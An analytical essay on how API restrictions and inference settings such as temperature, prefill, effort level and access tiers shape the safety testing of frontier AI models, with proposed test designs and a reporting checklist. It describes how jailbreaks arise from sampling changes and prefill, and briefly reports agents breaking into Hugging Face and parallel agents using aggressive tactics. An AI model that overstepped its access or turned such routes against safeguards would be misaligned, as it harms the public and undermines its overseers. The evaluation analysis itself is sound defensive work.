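OpenAI's API also drops the reasoning if the label identifying the end user changes between requests. This rule and the one on edited messages are new with GPT-6.2, so an experiment that worked on GPT-6 Astra may behave differently on the newer model. OpenAI reports the reason for each removal in the response. Anthropic does the same if the customer adds a specific header to the request.

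Anthropic ties reasoning to an account for two reasons. Encrypted blocks can contain private information that users can't see when they check a transcript before sharing it, and the rule prevents a stranger from extracting that information from a leaked transcript. The rule also makes it harder for people whose accounts Anthropic has banned to keep using their collected transcripts elsewhere. The privacy argument is a good one, and it would apply even if nobody practised distillation.

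But the rule also limits replication. Suppose a research group publishes a 50-turn conversation in which Fable 5.2 misbehaved on the last turn. If another group sends the whole transcript from its own account, it gets an ordinary response and no error, but the model has lost all its earlier reasoning. If the model now behaves well, the second group might wrongly conclude that the finding doesn't replicate. A better test would be to rerun the conversation from the start many times and report how often the misbehaviour occurs.

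The limits on switching models mostly apply in one direction. For example, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly lets reasoning pass to a more capable model in the same family but not to a less capable one. Anthropic says a less capable model may have weaker safeguards, which would make it a better target for someone trying to extract the reasoning.

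If a classifier blocks Fable 5.2 partway through a task and an older model such as Opus 5 takes over, the older model receives the messages and tool results but none of Fable 5.2's reasoning. These may show that the agent changed three files, but not why, or that it planned a fourth change. Neither a test of Opus 5 on complete tasks nor a test of Fable 5.2 that ends at the block covers this situation. Anthropic does examine the impact of fallback in the behavioural audit in its September card.

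### Why a developer might still test prefill

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already withdrawn prefill from customers on both models. The summary of the alignment results doesn't explain why Anthropic still tests it, though there are good reasons to.

Prefill is useful in safety tests mainly because a model can end up partway through something harmful even when no one uses prefill. A long agent run may go wrong gradually, or a customer may supply an edited history. In either case, the model has to stop and change direction after it appears to have agreed to continue. Prefill lets testers create a similar situation easily and under controlled conditions, so they can check whether a model can recover or only refuses at the start.

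Testing prefill also shows what would happen if the restriction failed. Only the API enforces the restriction, so it would disappear if someone stole the model's weights or if Anthropic made a mistake in the API. Keeping the test lets Anthropic compare new models with those from before the restriction.

The result is still weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would get a harmful answer from Sonnet 5. A developer that combined it with other tests in a single misbehaviour score would make the product look worse than it is, and could hide a change in the model's behaviour in situations that customers can create. The developer can avoid both problems by reporting the result separately and noting that the API rejects prefill. The same applies to tests that force a tool call on Fable 5.2 or put invented reasoning into its history.

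## Where a provider's limits do not apply

The ban on prefill and most of the other limits described so far are rules of Anthropic's API. Customers can also reach a model through cloud platforms, gateways and consumer apps, which have their own rules, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run. Temperature is a good setting to compare across these routes because developers have withdrawn it from most of their newest models and its effect is easy to calculate.

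### Rejected and ignored values

If a customer asks for a temperature of 0.2 on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic returns an error. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7, OpenRouter accepts requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k, but ignores the values.

A researcher could therefore publish a temperature that the model never used, as with Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the researcher's script saves the requested temperature next to each answer, the data will not show the error.

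A table of refusal rates at several temperatures might seem to show an effect of temperature even if only one temperature was used. If each of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of being refused at that temperature, two columns could easily differ by up to about 8 percentage points by chance.

Effort labels had the same problem. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its "reasoning.effort" field on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate field called "verbosity" did set the effort. Any comparison of low and max effort that used "reasoning.effort" before that date ran both at the default. OpenRouter still replaces some levels that a model doesn't support, such as xhigh, with one that it does.

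Dropping unsupported values is useful because it lets one program work with many models. LiteLLM, a gateway that customers can run themselves, raises an error by default but removes the value if the customer turns on an option called "drop_params", according to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*. LangWatch, another gateway, removes tuning parameters that a provider has no field for, but reports each removal in the response. This seems the best approach for research, because the request still works and the record stays accurate.

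The available effort levels can also depend on the interface. According to LiteLLM, GPT-6 Astra accepts max effort only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface, and the older Chat Completions interface only goes up to xhigh. A tester who uses Chat Completions therefore can't test the model at the highest effort level available to other customers.

| Route | Result of a request for temperature 0.2 |
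|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, Fable 5.1 | Error |
| OpenAI's API, GPT-6 Astra | Error |
| LiteLLM, default option, unsupported model | Error |
| LiteLLM with "drop_params", unsupported model | Succeeds without the value |
| OpenRouter, Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 5 | Succeeds without the value |
| Open weights on the researcher's own machine | Succeeds with the value |

### Cloud platforms

Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through its own API and through five services on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic stated on an older page that models with the same date in their name are identical on every platform. If this still holds for newer models, whose names have no date, any differences between platforms come from the settings and safeguards.

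The cloud platforms also have strict sampling rules. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 accepts only 1.0 for temperature and only 0.99 for top-p, and a request can't set both. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives a slightly wider top-p range for the previous model, from 0.99 up to but not including 1. As in the earlier top-p example, even a cutoff of 0.99 can eliminate a rare behaviour, such as compliance that would otherwise occur once in 200 runs.

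Testers need to check the page for the exact model. AWS's *Request and Response*, a general guide to Claude's parameters on Bedrock, still lists top-k values up to 500, but Fable 5.1 doesn't support top-k.

The platforms differ more in what happens after a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic offers automatic fallback for Fable 5.2 on its own API and on one of its two Google Cloud services. On Bedrock, customers must resend the request themselves. The same blocked prompt could therefore produce an answer from Opus 4.8 in a test on Anthropic's API and a refusal in a test on Bedrock. Bedrock still accepts an older computer-use tool that causes an error with Fable 5.2 on every other platform, so results from a test with that tool apply only to Bedrock customers.

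Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* describes one control over the output that does apply on every platform, a statistical watermark in text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Such watermarks usually work by slightly changing token sampling. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect meaning or quality, and it seems unlikely to affect refusals much, but an early version tested without it might sample tokens slightly differently from the released product.

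### Older models and consumer apps

Older models often let users change more settings. Anthropic began rejecting prefill with its 4.6 models and custom temperatures with Opus 4.7, so neither restriction covers Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Opus 4.5 remains available on platforms that Anthropic operates until 22 January 2027, 60 days after the company announced the model's retirement. Platforms run by partners, such as the Claude service that Google manages, have their own retirement dates.

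The extra settings are less worrying on an older model because it is less capable. A customer who wants help with a difficult attack could control the temperature only by using a model much less capable than Fable 5.2. But an older model can still give harmful advice or leak data in a prompt-injection attack, and removing a setting from new models does not protect companies that still use the old one.

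Consumer apps have fewer settings than the API. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. In its chat app, Anthropic writes the system prompt and its software manages the conversation history, so users can't set a temperature or write a prefill, but they can still ask the same question many times.

API results can therefore make a model look worse than it is for app users. In the self-harm test described earlier, Fable 5 did much better with the app's system prompt than with none.

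### Access tiers

Some limits depend on who the customer is. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, AWS (2026) described it as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, available to a small group that already had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it planned to expand access through a broader programme. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

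Wider access makes the model's own refusals more important. A few hand-picked partners are unlikely to attack anyone, but as the number of partners grows, so does the chance that an employee misuses the model or someone steals an account's key. With looser classifiers, protection depends more on the model's training and on monitoring.

The sixteen safety tests from the Fable 5 card compared earlier cover the two tiers very unevenly:

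| Version tested | Tests | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 only | 9 | Approved organisations |
| Fable 5 only | 1 | Any customer |
| Both | 2 | Each tier has its own result |
| Early or modified versions | 4 | No customer |

Most customers use Fable 5, which appears in only three of the sixteen tests. Leaving it out is reasonable for tests of dangerous ability, since the result without classifiers is an upper estimate for both tiers, but it is less helpful for tests of misuse. In the malicious coding test, for example, a Fable 5 customer would also face the classifiers, so the combined protection is probably higher than Mythos 5's refusal rate by an unknown amount.

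The tiers can also have different API rules. Fable 5.1 runs a check on edited conversations that Mythos 5.1 doesn't, so results from testing edited conversations on one may not apply to the other.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme is a comparable arrangement for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI tested behaviour at maximum effort without the safeguards that apply to customers, so the results don't exactly describe what an ordinary customer gets.

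Other companies often leave out this context when they repeat scores. LiteLLM's announcement of support for Astra lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench but doesn't mention safeguards or access tiers. An ordinary customer probably couldn't reproduce that score, because OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities. When the same benchmark was run on Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers flagged nearly every run.

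### DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI

Three other developers had quite different rules in their 2025 documentation. Their newer models may follow different ones.

DeepSeek listed temperature, top-p and the two repetition penalties as unsupported on its reasoning model. To stay compatible with existing software, its API accepted requests that set them, but the values had no effect. Requests for log probabilities caused an error.

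DeepSeek's API also converted the temperatures that customers requested for DeepSeek-V3-0324, a chat model released in March 2025. It multiplied values up to 1 by 0.3 and subtracted 0.7 from higher ones, so a customer who asked for 1 got 0.3. In the two-continuation example, the chance of compliance is about 1 in 56 at a temperature of 1 and 1 in 600,000 at 0.3. Testers using the API and testers running the downloaded weights could both accurately report that they had requested a temperature of 1 and still get very different results.

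Mistral kept most of the controls that Anthropic has removed. Customers could set temperatures up to 1.5, although Mistral recommended 0 to 0.7. They could also fix the random seed, request several answers at once and write the start of the model's reply. An optional safety prompt was off by default, so a test with it on would have applied only to customers who turned it on.

xAI allowed temperatures from 0 to 2 in its general API reference. Its reasoning models returned an error for repetition penalties and stop sequences (strings that end the output when they appear). Grok 4 also rejected the effort setting.

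### Open-weight models

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls every setting, because the limits in the developer's API apply only to that API. They can choose any temperature, write a prefill, edit the reasoning, remove the system prompt and let an agent run for as long as they can pay for the hardware. For example, DeepSeek's API may ignore a temperature of 2, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model at that temperature.

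Most users pay a hosting company to run the weights, and the company adds its own rules. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for a model across several hosts. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that a host that doesn't support a parameter can still receive the request and will ignore the value. Suppose a researcher sends prompts from the two-continuation example at a temperature of 2, and 60% go to hosts that apply it while the other 40% go to hosts that ignore it and use 1. The measured compliance rate would be about 7.9% (0.6 × 11.9% + 0.4 × 1.8%), which isn't the rate at either temperature.

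Hosts may also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower precision to save memory. OpenRouter warns that this can make a model perform worse on some prompts. A safety result at full precision may therefore not hold for a cheaper host's version, and ten attempts on one prompt may not all reach the same version. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing one host and precision, turning off fallback to other hosts, and requiring support for every parameter in the request.

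Testers of open-weight models have often varied the sampling settings themselves. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta, Xia and colleagues (2023) changed temperature, top-k and top-p, and removed the system prompt. They reported that the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to more than 95% across 11 models. They selected from dozens of answers per prompt, so some of the increase came from repeated attempts. Larsen's 2025 study of four newer models, described earlier, tested a narrower range of temperatures but ran each one with five seeds.

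Someone with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing, which a test of inference settings alone would miss. OpenAI tested this risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with hacking challenges in a coding environment. These models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's High threshold in both areas. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

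Testing a model that no longer refuses covers many settings at once, because such a model doesn't need an unusual temperature or a prefill to produce harmful answers. The results still depend on the tools and token budgets that OpenAI used in 2025. Users can keep running the same weights with better agent software and larger budgets, and OpenAI can't retire the copies they have downloaded.

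## Choosing test settings that match what is sold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests should match the access attackers will have, which includes fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The worst-case training of the gpt-oss models follows this principle. Customers of a closed model can't change its weights, but they can choose its effort level, mode and token budget, so the same principle implies testing at the settings they can select.

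### What the rules ask for

OpenAI's framework has the most specific rule. When testing for dangerous abilities, OpenAI aims to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". It also uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best agent software available. OpenAI doesn't define the highest tier. On GPT-6 Astra it would presumably be max effort in pro mode. But max isn't the strongest level on every task, so a tester who took the rule literally would first have to find the strongest settings. The rule also seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to retest GPT-5's pro version only on biology, unless "approximate" allows proxies.

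This rule applies to abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, not to refusals or conduct. It may also change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

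In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with a model. Scaffolding is the software around the model, such as an agent program. Google decides what is appropriate, but it acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative.

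Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific. It requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports with evidence about each covered model's capabilities and behaviour, but its rules for these reports don't mention effort levels, attempts or token budgets. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong overall argument instead. That is reasonable because last year's tests are often too easy, but it also means that nobody can check Anthropic's tests against promised settings.

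Some developers have published even less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares at least twelve companies' policies and finds that only seven cover elicitation.

The European Union's rules come closest to naming inference settings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both what attackers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists test-time compute and rate limits among what testers can adapt. Its comparison of eight developers includes 2025 examples such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on weapons of mass destruction.

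The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also asks signatories to consider "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The chapter explains that these resources can change a model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective. This goes further than OpenAI's rule because it makes settings relevant to tests of safeguards as well as ability.

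### Which rules are binding

The three company frameworks are the companies' own policies, and Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a provider can show compliance without following the code, and that the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. A signatory that always tested at low effort would therefore have trouble defending its tests to the Commission, but no EU rule requires testing at the maximum effort setting.

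Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its work on benchmark evaluations, is also voluntary. OpenAI names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one influence on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both a California law on frontier AI and the EU code. In that document's chapter on risk assessment, OpenAI repeats that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on ability, but it does not repeat that testers should use the highest-capability settings. OpenAI's most specific commitment on settings is therefore in its own voluntary framework, not in the document it wrote for regulators.

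### Whether a new setting triggers a new test

Suppose a provider adds an effort level above max to a model it already sells, without changing the weights. Customers can now get better results from the model, but the provider may not have to test it again, depending on how its policy defines a change.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must re-examine an existing model if a significant change in deployment conditions means that its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are fine-tuning, releasing the weights and "significant new features". A new top effort level or a pro mode could well count as a significant new feature. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. A higher rate limit seems much less likely to reach that group, although it lets customers run more attempts and more agents in the same time.

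Google's policy fits this case less well. After a model's first release, Google repeats the full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google checks for such improvements when a post-training run ends, so adding a new effort level without changing the weights wouldn't prompt the routine check. Google could still treat the new setting as a new version, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card.

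Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. A new setting isn't a new model, so on a plain reading Anthropic wouldn't have to analyse it until the next scheduled report, which could be months away.

OpenAI's governance framework suggests a better trigger. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding. A developer could include inference settings in that record, for example by stating that its conclusion assumes no effort level above max and no further gain in cyber scores beyond 100 million tokens. Anyone who later added a higher level, or found that scores were still rising at the limit, would know to revisit the conclusion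 without having to argue about whether the change was "significant".

### Reducing 30 combinations to four

A model with five effort levels, two modes (standard and pro) and three token budgets (1 million, 10 million and 100 million) would have 30 combinations of settings. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, testing one combination takes 500 runs, testing four takes 2,000, and testing all 30 takes 15,000.

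The number of runs is a poor guide to the cost. If every run used its full budget at the price calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, all 30 combinations would cost about $1.08 million, and the largest-budget runs would account for 90% of that. Four combinations at the largest budget would cost up to $390,000. Actual costs would be lower because many runs finish early.

Testers usually don't need separate runs for the smaller budgets. A run limited to 100 million tokens passes 1 million and 10 million, so a tester who records when each success or violation happened can work out the results for all three. This leaves ten pairs of effort level and mode. The shortcut fails if the model's behaviour depends on the limit. METR's software, for instance, reminds models to submit an answer before their tokens run out, so a run with a small budget can end differently from the first part of a long one.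 In that case, the tester should run at least one smaller budget separately.

The right four pairs depend on the kind of test:

| Ability | Conduct | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, standard mode | Lowest effort, standard mode | Lowest effort, standard mode |
| High effort, pro mode | Default effort, standard mode | Lowest effort, pro mode |
| Max effort, standard mode | Max effort, standard mode | Max effort, standard mode |
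| Max effort, pro mode | Default effort, pro mode | Max effort, pro mode |

When testing ability, the tester wants to find the strongest configuration. The tester includes high effort as well as max in case the model overthinks at max. Testing both levels in both modes also shows whether mode and effort interact. Suppose that in standard mode the model solves 20% of tasks at high and 25% at max, and that in pro mode it solves 30% at high. If the two gains add, it should solve 35% at max in pro mode, which the tester can check by running that combination too.

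Tests of conduct start with the default, because most customers probably use it. Each of the other three pairs changes one setting from the default, so a difference in behaviour has only one likely cause. The lowest level gives a monitor the least reasoning to read, and max gives the model the most opportunity to look for a way round an obstacle. Pro mode needs a separate test if its hidden runs can use tools, because even discarded runs can do damage.

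Nobody knows in advance whether more effort or pro mode makes a model easier to attack, so it makes sense to test safeguards at both ends of both settings. Five attempts per prompt are too few for this, because a prompt that works 10% of the time would fail all five 59% of the time and look safe. Using 25 prompts with 20 attempts each also takes 500 runs and reduces that chance to 12%, but it covers fewer kinds of attack.

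The three kinds of test need separate runs because the tasks and safeguards differ. Together they take 6,000 runs, while testing every combination would take 45,000.

### What the smaller design can miss

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 1% of runs at default effort in standard mode, and max effort or pro mode alone raises this to 2%. A tester who had only the conduct results would probably expect about 3% for max effort in pro mode, since none of the 2,000 runs would use that combination. But the actual rate could be 20% if several persistent runs work on the same files and interfere with each other. Such interference is plausible because Anthropic has already seen parallel agents use aggressive tactics against each other during internal use.

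Testing only the ends of a range can also miss a problem in the middle. OpenAI found that the drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was especially large at medium effort. The safeguard column omits that setting, and the conduct column includes it only if it is the default.

A tester can check for unexpectedly high failure rates with only 600 more runs, by running each of the 100 tasks once at each of the six remaining pairs. A 20% failure rate at any one pair would almost certainly show up, and a 2% rate would produce at least one failure 87% of the time. One failure wouldn't be enough to estimate a rate, but the tester would know where to look next. The total would be 2,600 runs, about a sixth of the full design.

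For rare failures, even 500 runs per pair are too few. As calculated earlier, distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 runs at each setting. Four pairs would then need 4,400 runs, less than a third of the 15,000. I would rather a developer use the runs it saves to test these pairs more precisely than test every combination with too few runs, because 30 imprecise results would produce several apparent differences by chance.

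Even the full 15,000 runs wouldn't cover everything customers can do. They can write their own system prompt, connect their own tools, or plan at max effort and carry out the plan at low effort. No test design can include every such case, so testers should choose extra cases from what customers are known to do.

### Testing, restricting and monitoring

A developer has three main ways to deal with a setting it hasn't tested. It can test the setting, stop selling it, or sell it and watch what happens.

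Testing is the only option that can show before release whether a model has a dangerous ability. That matters most for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The results also remain relevant if someone steals the weights, because the ability doesn't depend on the provider's API.

The main difficulty is time and computing. A large developer can afford $390,000, but an outside group probably can't, and Apollo had only three days with Astra. Ability tests also require developers to switch safeguards off, which is itself risky, as was clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A model also may not behave worst at an extreme setting.

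Restricting a setting is quicker. If nobody can select pro mode, the 30 combinations become 15, and the provider can make the change in a day, even after release. Restrictions also work against attackers whom a monitor would miss. They are probably best used temporarily. A provider could launch a model with only the settings it has tested, then add a new effort level or pro mode once it has the test results. Permanent restrictions make less sense for effort, because customers get value from it. Restrictions don't work for the number of attempts or the total token budget, because customers control those in their own programs.

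Much of the harm from permanent restrictions falls on outside researchers, who lose the temperature comparisons, prefill tests and log probabilities described earlier. The developer can still use all of these internally, so no one else can check its claims.

Providers could avoid most of this loss by giving vetted researchers contractual access to the withdrawn controls. Log probabilities would need more care than temperature or prefill, since they can leak part of the model. Otherwise, the arrangement would only take staff time, which seems worthwhile if it lets someone else check the results.

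Monitoring covers whatever customers do, including using combinations of settings that no tester thought of. OpenAI allows for a safety case based on the claim that "monitors can stop or catch malicious users" before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI thinks measures such as post-release monitoring may work better than pre-release model evaluations. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which become easier to recognise as they grow. Monitoring also shows how often customers use each setting, which helps testers decide which settings to test more.

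But monitoring can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If the same overhead applied to customers' use, monitoring would cost more than the $390,000 test once customers had used about $2 million worth of the model, and its cost would keep rising with use. Monitors also have less to check when a model writes little reasoning, don't cover models run from downloaded weights, and detect some harm only after it has started.

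I think the case for testing before release is clearest for ability, because the decision to release depends on it. For conduct, a modest test followed by monitoring is probably the better use of money, since the failures that matter may be too rare to find in a few thousand runs. Safeguards need both thorough testing and monitoring, because attackers will keep inventing methods that weren't in the test. Restriction is most useful as a temporary measure, or for a control such as prefill that has a plausible risk and reasonable substitutes.

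### A reporting checklist

Readers need to know which settings a developer tested. The table shows a short checklist completed for one test in Anthropic's June 2026 card. In that test, Mythos 5 received malicious requests in Anthropic's coding product.

| Field | Value in the card | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos 5 | Most customers use Fable 5 |
| Safeguards | Off | Fable 5 customers also face classifiers |
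| Number of requests | 61 | Shows how broad the test is |
| Attempts per request | 10 | Affects the chance of seeing a rare failure |
| Reasoning effort | **Blank** | Customers can choose among several levels |
| Temperature and top-p | **Blank** | The default can change later |
| Token limit | **Blank** | A low limit can cut off a harmful task |
| Average result | 90.25% refused | Allows comparison with other models |
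| Failures for each request | **Blank** | Shows whether repeated attempts help an attacker |

Four of the nine fields are blank. Anthropic could fill in the first three in a single line, such as "max effort, default sampling at temperature 1, 128,000 output tokens per request". (These values are only an example.)

Filling the last blank takes slightly more care, because a list of the requests that worked would help attackers. Anthropic could publish how many times each request succeeded without giving its wording. That would show whether the successes came from a few requests or were spread across most of them.

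Reports on long agent tests need a few more fields. The most useful are the average number of tokens used, the share of failed runs that hit the token limit, and whether the program gave the model a count of its remaining tokens. For models with a pro mode, the developer should also state which mode it tested.

Developers could report this information under their existing policies. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments, subject to redactions. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report for external review, the reviewers have to judge whether it contains enough information to assess the risks, and they could start by asking Anthropic to fill in the blank fields.
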